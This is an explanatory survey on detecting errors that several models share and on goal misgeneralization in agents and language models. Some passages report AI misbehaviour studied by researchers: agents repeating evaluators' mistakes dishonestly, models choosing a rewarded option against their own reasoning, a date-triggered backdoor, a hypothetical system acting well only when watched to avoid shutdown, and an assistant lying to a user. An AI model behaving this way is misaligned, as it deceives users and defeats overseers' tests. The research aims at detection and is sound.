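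1. Take an evaluator, such as a radiologist, who grades an agent's answers and makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions.
2. Compare two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator would give.
3. During training these answers are always the same, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals.
4. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions therefore gets full marks in training.
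5. If the training method might return any agent that does this well, it might return that one. Under conditions where the evaluator is wrong, the agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes even though it knows better.

The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the radiologist always marks small collapses as healthy. An agent that can recognise these cases then gets more reward for repeating the mistake than for being honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every agent that maximises reward will be dishonest in this way.

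With a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. It applies to training methods that are "indifferent between robustly capable agents", meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could return any agent that performs optimally in training. Real training methods have inductive biases, and a method's biases might strongly favour honest agents. If the developers could show that theirs did, the theorem would not apply. If they had another source of correct answers, they could also extend the training to conditions where the evaluator would normally be wrong. That would remove the ambiguity for those conditions but not for others where the evaluator is wrong.

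The theorem also leaves open what developers could achieve by looking inside the agent. Two agents that give identical answers may compute them differently, as the direct translator and the human simulator do, so feedback that depended on the computation could favour the honest agent even on the original training inputs. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work, but the developers would first have to recognise what the agent believes, and it may not have beliefs that people can interpret. The proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it might be hard even to define an honest answer.

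## Finding the errors on which models agree

When models make the same error, they agree, so an alarm triggered by disagreement never flags it. Training another model to disagree with them can reveal some of these errors. An engineer can also search the agreed answers directly, but each search method misses different errors.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, an engineer can tell it has made a mistake without knowing which claim is true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions within single models, on tasks where people cannot easily check the answers. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the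 defendant's record.

Gorbett and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of models. They tested fifteen open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. On four of their five datasets, they could pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two was true. Each model judged the two claims separately. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor. It gives a minimum for the rate of false agreement and can be computed without labels.

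Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. An engineer who doesn't know which claims are true sees six shared contradictions and can conclude that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs. The real figure is 10%, because in the other four pairs both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the engineer can't distinguish from two correct answers.

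| What the two models accept | What the engineer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Both accept both claims | They share an error |
| They have exactly one accepted claim in common | They share an error if that claim is false |
| They have no accepted claim in common | They have not accepted the same false claim |

Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabelled answers can give a higher minimum. If the other claim in the middle row were the true one, a correct agreement would become a shared error, but all the answers would stay the same.

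A shared wrong rule usually falls into that middle row, because a rule tends to give consistent answers. The hospital's ten classifiers find no drain in an untreated patient, so they would accept "the lungs are healthy" and reject "a lung has collapsed". Contradictions are more common in models that have no settled rule, or that say yes too readily. Before correcting for the models' bias towards "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. After the correction, the range fell to 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was then false, but the contradictions could certify only 2% to 11% as false.

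The method also depends on the statements in each pair contradicting each other. "The left lung has collapsed" and "the right lung has collapsed" can both be true, so two models that accept both may have made no mistake.

### Reading the models' activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a claim, may contain information that its answer leaves out. To test this, Gorbett and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each model to predict from its activations whether a claim is true. Comparing two models' probe predictions instead of their answers lowered false agreement from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%.

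| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than the errors in the answers (0.28 against 0.25).

Mixing model families lowers the correlation but barely changes false agreement, because correlation accounts for only about half of it. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by family.

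Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector that takes the claims both probes accepted and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on new claims from its training dataset. Among the 10% of claims it ranked highest, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. On unseen datasets, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, and in some cases the detector ranked claims worse than chance. This is a serious weakness because engineers would most need the detector in new settings where they have no labels and so can't measure the errors directly.

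A simpler score needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranked claims by how close the less certain probe was to changing its answer, and reached 0.77 with one kind of probe and 0.71 with the other. Such a score can find errors on which at least one model has low confidence. It would not help with the hospital's classifiers, which all classify the untreated patient as healthy with high confidence.

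### Checking a random sample

A random audit can find shared errors even if the models are confident and consistent. Suppose a share ε of the agreed answers are wrong and a doctor checks n of them, chosen at random. Each is right with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that the sample contains no error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

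n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

For an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the doctor has to check 299 cases. Rarer errors need much larger samples.

| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Cases for a 95% chance of finding one | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small error rates, the 95% figure is close to 3/ε, an approximation known as the rule of three.

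The same calculation applies to a clean audit. If all 299 answers are right, the doctor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. There may still be errors, and they may be harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests for harmful outputs. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, a standard set of 313 prompts will produce no harmful responses 73% of the time.

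An overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group of patients. To be 95% confident about ten groups at once, the hospital can allow each group a 0.5% chance of a misleading result instead of 5%, following the method in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026). It then needs 528 cases from each group to rule out a 1% error rate.

These figures assume independent cases and a sample size fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995, notes that related cases can invalidate the calculation and that an auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different method. The sample must also come from the answers people will use. If a system picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, auditing ordinary candidates will understate the errors among those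 it picks.

### References outside the models

An audit needs a source of correct answers. Ding used answer keys to check how reliable a model's repeated answers were. Students on a university course had asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, graduate-level science questions, repeating each question fifty times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

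Correctly labelled test data can still miss errors if it covers only familiar cases. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain. Its AUROC was 0.98 on test images with the same pattern, but 0.65 on a set balanced between patients with and without drains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development.

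Later outcomes avoid this problem if the hospital follows up all its patients. A collapsed lung will usually cause further symptoms, whatever the classifiers output. But some patients who are sent home will go to a different hospital next time, and the first hospital may then record a missed collapse as a correct answer. Following up only the patients the models classify as sick would be worse, because it would leave out every collapse that all the models missed.

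Exact verifiers, such as proof checkers and software tests, do not share the models' biases, but they check only what someone has specified. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had all passed 200 tests, and many still failed on the same inputs. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

A radiologist can see the edge of a collapsed lung, which the models ignore. But a radiologist who first sees ten models agree may look less carefully, so it is safer to record the radiologist's judgement before showing the models' answers, as Cohn and colleagues did. Even that fails if the models learned their mistake from people. If radiologists routinely overlook small collapses and the training labels came from their reports, another radiologist may confirm the error. A different kind of test, such as a CT scan, would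 be a better reference. A second reference whose errors are independent of the first's also helps to separate the models' shared error from noise in the reference.

### Changing one feature at a time

An engineer who suspects a particular rule can test for it more directly. For example, they can add a drain to an X-ray of healthy lungs and leave everything else unchanged. The lung rule still gives "healthy", but the drain rule now gives "collapsed". If all ten models change their answers, they share the drain rule. The test requires no diagnosis, because adding a drain to the picture does not change the lung.

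Weng and colleagues did this with a diffusion model that edits existing pictures. They trained networks on three sets of X-rays that differed in how strongly drains were correlated with collapsed lungs, then measured how edits changed the predicted probability of collapse.

| Sick patients in the training data who had a drain | Average change after adding a drain | Average change after removing a drain |
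|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Adding drains showed how much each network relied on them. Removing drains had little effect even on the most biased network, so an engineer who tried only that edit could have missed the problem.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made the opposite change. They erased the disease and kept the spurious feature. Real images of this kind are scarce. In the collection they used, only 1% showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test set contained just 16 such images. Editing gave them more than 600. They ran a similar test on networks that detect COVID-19, erasing signs of the disease but keeping marks that revealed where the X-ray came from. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

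| Task | Training | Original test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Ordinary | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Different data, and also outlining collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 | Infected and uninfected patients from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | All patients from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The better-trained networks performed well on the edited images, so poor editing cannot explain most of the failures. Retraining the ordinary collapsed-lung networks would have given little warning, because two runs that are each wrong on 82% of the edited images must share errors on at least 64% of them. The COVID-19 results also show that an ordinary test can mislead, since the network that scored 99.1% was the one to avoid.

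Image-editing models can learn the same false association as the classifiers. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an earlier editing method to remove a collapsed lung from X-rays, it sometimes removed the drain as well, because the two usually appear together in its training images. Their own method prevents this by marking one region to change and another to keep, but someone has to outline both. Edits can also leave artefacts that affect a classifier's answer. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) therefore compares each edit with a random control change. It also advises against using the same generator to train and test a classifier, since the classifier could learn to agree with that generator's edits and only appear robust.

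A test that finds no problem rules out only reliance on the feature the engineer changed. If the ten models ignore an added drain, they may still rely on the heart-monitor wires or text printed at the edge of the image. Pérez-García and colleagues had to predict the likely failures by hand, and they list automating this as future work.

### Where the guess can come from

Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, offers one way to find candidate rules. An older technique groups the heat maps of many images, so that a person may notice a cluster in which the model responds to something irrelevant. More recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. In an object detector, for example, *BlueGlass*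 (2025) found a feature that responded strongly to hands, which suggests that the detector may sometimes rely on a nearby hand instead of the object.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this on the chest-drain problem. They used 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no one else did. Their method worked as follows:

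1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network pretrained on chest X-rays, which gives 12,288 features.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate sick from healthy patients in the training data.
3. Have a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe what each feature highlights and score how likely it is to be a spurious cue. The language model receives no labels for drains.
4. Train the classifier again with a penalty for relying on the highest-scoring features.

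The language model gave one of its highest scores to the line of a chest drain crossing the lung. It also picked out heart-monitor wires, printed text and image borders. With ordinary training, the classifier was right on only 33.3% of patients in the group where it did worst. Training on data balanced between patients with and without drains raised this to 56.0%, and some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded this without using drain labels to choose the features.

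This is good evidence that interpretability can supply the guess, but weaker evidence that it can replace outside data. To turn the features into a penalty, Fel and colleagues used another 600 X-rays, balanced between patients with and without drains, which included the exceptions missing from the training set. They also chose the settings by accuracy on the group where the model did worst, which requires drain labels. Each group in the test had only 25 images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

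Other methods need different outside information. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by images that belong to different classes but get the same answer from a model, so it needs labelled examples of the model's mistakes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces connections between features inside an image network and flags features that the network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in an unbiased setting. It does this without human annotation, but still needs some way to determine what an unbiased setting looks like.

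A list of features will also contain false leads. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that when researchers examine thousands of features, many will correlate with any target by chance. At a 5% significance level, about 600 of 12,288 irrelevant features would appear to be related to the target. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the models follow a candidate rule.

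*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) proposes superficial patterns that a text classifier may rely on, then tests whether it does. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's answer changes. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct label.

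This process produced ten candidate rules for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT followed nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design but more extensive pretraining, followed six of those nine. The results were the same for all three random seeds. Comparing the two models could therefore expose errors caused by the three rules that only BERT followed, but would often miss errors caused by the six they shared. The tenth rule strongly predicted the label in the data, but neither model used it, which a search of the data alone would not have revealed.

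Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can find only rules that fit in a short program. It can detect that a classifier reacts to the word "never" or to a long sentence, but not that the classifier favours a particular topic or writing style.

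## What this means for detecting goal misgeneralization

A classifier that relies on the chest drain just returns a wrong label, but an agent with a proxy goal uses all its other skills to reach the wrong place. The best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin they were trained to collect.

### Running past the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

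The training levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese around the corner during training, agents still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

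In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow", and nobody can tell which they meant from the agent's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a formula for telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares how probable a path is for an agent heading towards some goal with how probable it is for a system that only reacts to its immediate surroundings. On artificial paths through a grid, the formula gave a 7% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths that imitated a loss of skill. It gave 99.99% for paths to either the right place or the wrong place, so an agent with the wrong goal can score as well on a test of competence as one with the right goal.

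### What ten agents would show

Suppose an engineer trains ten CoinRun agents from different seeds and compares where they go.

| What the agents learned | Coin at the end | Coin moved off the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| All learned to get the coin | All get the coin | All get the coin |
| All learned to run right | All get the coin | All run to the end |
| Some learned each goal | All get the coin | Some get it, others run to the end |

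The three ensembles look the same until the coin moves, and then only the third triggers a disagreement alarm. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved alike across seeds, so they fit the second row. Watching one agent run past a coin it could have reached would have revealed more than comparing ten agents with each other.

Moving the coin does not always distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs right, because the second agent still collects the coin if it lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple policy that only moves right, sometimes jumping, and it got the coin in 55.5% of levels with random coin positions. A single success is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin. Ten successes in ten levels would be much stronger evidence, because the simple policy would manage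 that only about 0.3% of the time.

Comparing where agents end up would be more useful than comparing their individual actions, since two agents with the same goal may jump at different moments. An engineer could also compare reward models that predict the reward from a picture of the game. In training, the coin and the end wall always appear together when the agent earns its reward, so a reward model could learn to respond to either. A picture of the wall without a coin would distinguish models that respond to the coin from models that respond to the wall. But if every model had learned to respond to the wall, they would all score that picture highly.

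### Two proxies in one agent

Different parts of a single agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Both took their input from the same image network. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

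The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

In this test, comparing the actor with the critic would have revealed a conflict between them, but not the intended goal, since neither had learned to value the coin. On levels with a solid wall and a moved coin, the comparison would have shown little conflict, because moving right also leads to the wall.

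### Asking for help when uncertain

A single agent could also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, using an agent trained on moved coins as the helper. They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on how strongly the first agent favoured its chosen action over the others. Help improved the results, but the agent asked for it mostly at the end wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

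The researchers then trained a separate controller on the test levels to decide when to ask. When the controller could see the game, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. When it had only the first agent's internal representation of the game, it asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and it asked mostly near ledges.

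Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent does not represent the coin. If so, no measure of its uncertainty could flag a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, because the controller may have relied on ledges only because they were a good enough guide. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin may have weakly influenced them.

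### Examples outside games

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The researchers gave it ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as "j + o − 6". Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The rule "ask at least one question first" fitted all ten examples as well as the intended rule.

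A second example is less certain. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then applied that goal to a harmful one. However, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this. If so, the advice resulted from faulty feedback rather than misgeneralization.

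### Two candidate goals and one bit of feedback

*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping every rule that fits the training data and asking a person when the rules disagree. Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar in CoinRun, using ACE, which they describe as a proprietary algorithm:

1. Train an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and save the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward information there.
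3. Use ACE to compare these images with the training images and produce two candidate reward functions. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which is correct. The answer is one bit of information.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as the reward.

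They also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the question and pursued the average of the two candidates. The results come from 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal the person chose | 71.7% |

The method clearly changed what the agent did. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no result for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from a lack of skill. They also don't report how much the results varied between seeds, and the standard agent had no extra training in the new setting.

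One bit from a person was enough because there were only two candidate goals and one was right. The method also needed levels in which achieving one goal didn't automatically achieve the other, and the goals had to be recognisable to a person in a picture. The prudent agent could do fairly well without the person's answer because it could often collect the coin and also reach the end. A hospital's classifier can't compromise in this way, since it can't label the same patient both collapsed and healthy.

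In one game with a known ambiguity, ACE recovered the intended goal without new rewards. This doesn't show how often it would work when nobody knows what the proxy is, so it doesn't support Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization.

### Playing the rare levels more often

Another approach is to train the agent on more levels in which the goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls these distinguishing levels, and first shows why ordinary training can fail even when it includes some. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible.

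An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero loss on the other levels and a loss of at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop with this agent. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, the agent's average loss is at most 0.01 even though it ignores the true goal.

Minimax regret training removes the protection that rarity gives the proxy. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus its own return. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to make that regret as small as possible. The guarantee follows in three steps:

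1. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret everywhere.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from zero to 10%. In one game, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests.

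Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The researchers compared ordinary training with two approximations to minimax regret training. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, and the other also makes small edits to them. In the corner game, every version of these methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels. The best version, which combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible return, was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

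The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside such simple games. When the editing method had to estimate it from the agent's best result so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated both the best possible return and the agents' regret on those levels. The methods also failed when the initial levels included no distinguishing ones, unless the edits could create some. And they assume designers can reward the right behaviour in those levels.

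If that reward is available, regret can reveal errors that a disagreement alarm misses. Ten agents that all ignore the cheese agree with each other, but each has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved.

### Language models trained on ambiguous data

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with three seeds, on grade-school maths questions. The right answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 questions with shuffled answers.

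How often a model chose A depended heavily on its base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of the test questions and Llama 3.1-8B on 94%, while larger Qwen models remained accurate. The first two would agree on at least 93% of the questions, although A was wrong on about three quarters of them. Comparing either with a larger Qwen model would have exposed most of these errors. How quickly and strongly the models came to favour A also varied between seeds.

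Some models worked out the right answer and still chose A. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but selected A. A language model judge found such mismatches in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, while a stricter check of the final number found 19%. Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer can therefore expose a shared rule that comparing answers across models would miss, at least when the reasoning is still sound.

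Comparing models from different families would not have exposed the wrong rule they shared in an experiment from *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026). Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in which the label "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the three models chose that option on 97%, 100% and 100% of questions. Given the same misplaced labels, all three would therefore agree on the wrong answer at least 97% of the time. Without the label, their accuracy averaged 72% to 78%, so an ordinary test would have shown little sign of the problem.

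A nonsense word in place of "reward" had the same effect, so the word itself was not the cause. Telling the Qwen and Gemma models to ignore the label did not help. On a science test, three Qwen runs with different seeds followed a misplaced label an average of 94.6% of the time when the label had always been right in training, and 5.3% when it had been right half the time.

In both experiments, the researchers planted extreme confounds. The experiments also show less about goals than CoinRun does, because choosing a labelled option could be a simple habit. Jia and Wu say their results alone do not show an internalized goal.

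### What silence and disagreement prove

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that training nearly always produces agents that seek the coin, a 30% chance that it nearly always produces agents that run right, and a 20% chance that it produces each kind half the time. Ten agents then agree on a level where the two goals lead to different places. If training produced each kind half the time, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time, so their agreement almost rules out that possibility. The other two rise to about 62.5% and 37.5%, but the odds between them are still 5 to 3.

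Disagreement is more informative than agreement, unless it only reflects a difference in skill. If two agents head for different places when both could reach the coin, at least one has not learned the intended goal, and the training did not determine which goal agents would learn. Both agents may still have the wrong goal, as the conflict between the actor and the critic showed.

A lack of disagreement between models also gives no evidence about how they behave in conditions that nobody tests. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a language model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film. Copies of such a model could agree in every test that left out the date.

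One way to choose better tests is to study which goals a training process tends to produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by testing agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 new environments each.

A capable agent might also recognise a test. *Goal Misgeneralization* considers a hypothetical system that has an unintended goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The system would behave well whenever it expected them to be watching, so even a direct test with a moved coin could fail to reveal the unintended goal.

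### Whether a capable agent would ask

One objection is that a more capable agent would not need such tests. If it saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would realise that its training fitted two goals and ask which one its designers meant. The reasoning is that an agent that can do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit the same data and find out which is true.

The weak point is the step from noticing the ambiguity to asking about it. An agent that aims to do what its designers meant has a reason to ask, because it needs the answer to know what to do. An agent that aims to reach the right-hand end has no reason to ask, even if it works out that the designers wanted the coin, because running right still achieves its goal.

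*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an imagined scheduling assistant. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learned to arrange Alice's social life by booking restaurants, which was what she wanted. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant understands her preference, but its goal is to book restaurants, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease to persuade her to go out. Greater capability makes this assistant more persuasive without changing its goal.

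A real agent in the same study had all the information it needed to notice its mistake. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner too. It did worse than an agent acting at random, even though it received its past rewards, including the penalties, as an input. This agent was much less capable than the one in the objection, so its behaviour shows only that evidence of a mistake does not always lead to a correction.

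The objection is stronger for systems designed to remain uncertain about their goal, such as Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which asks a person when its hypotheses conflict. Developers can also train a language model to ask about unclear instructions, but that training can misgeneralize too. Gopher asked a question before adding 6 and 2 because every example it was given included one.
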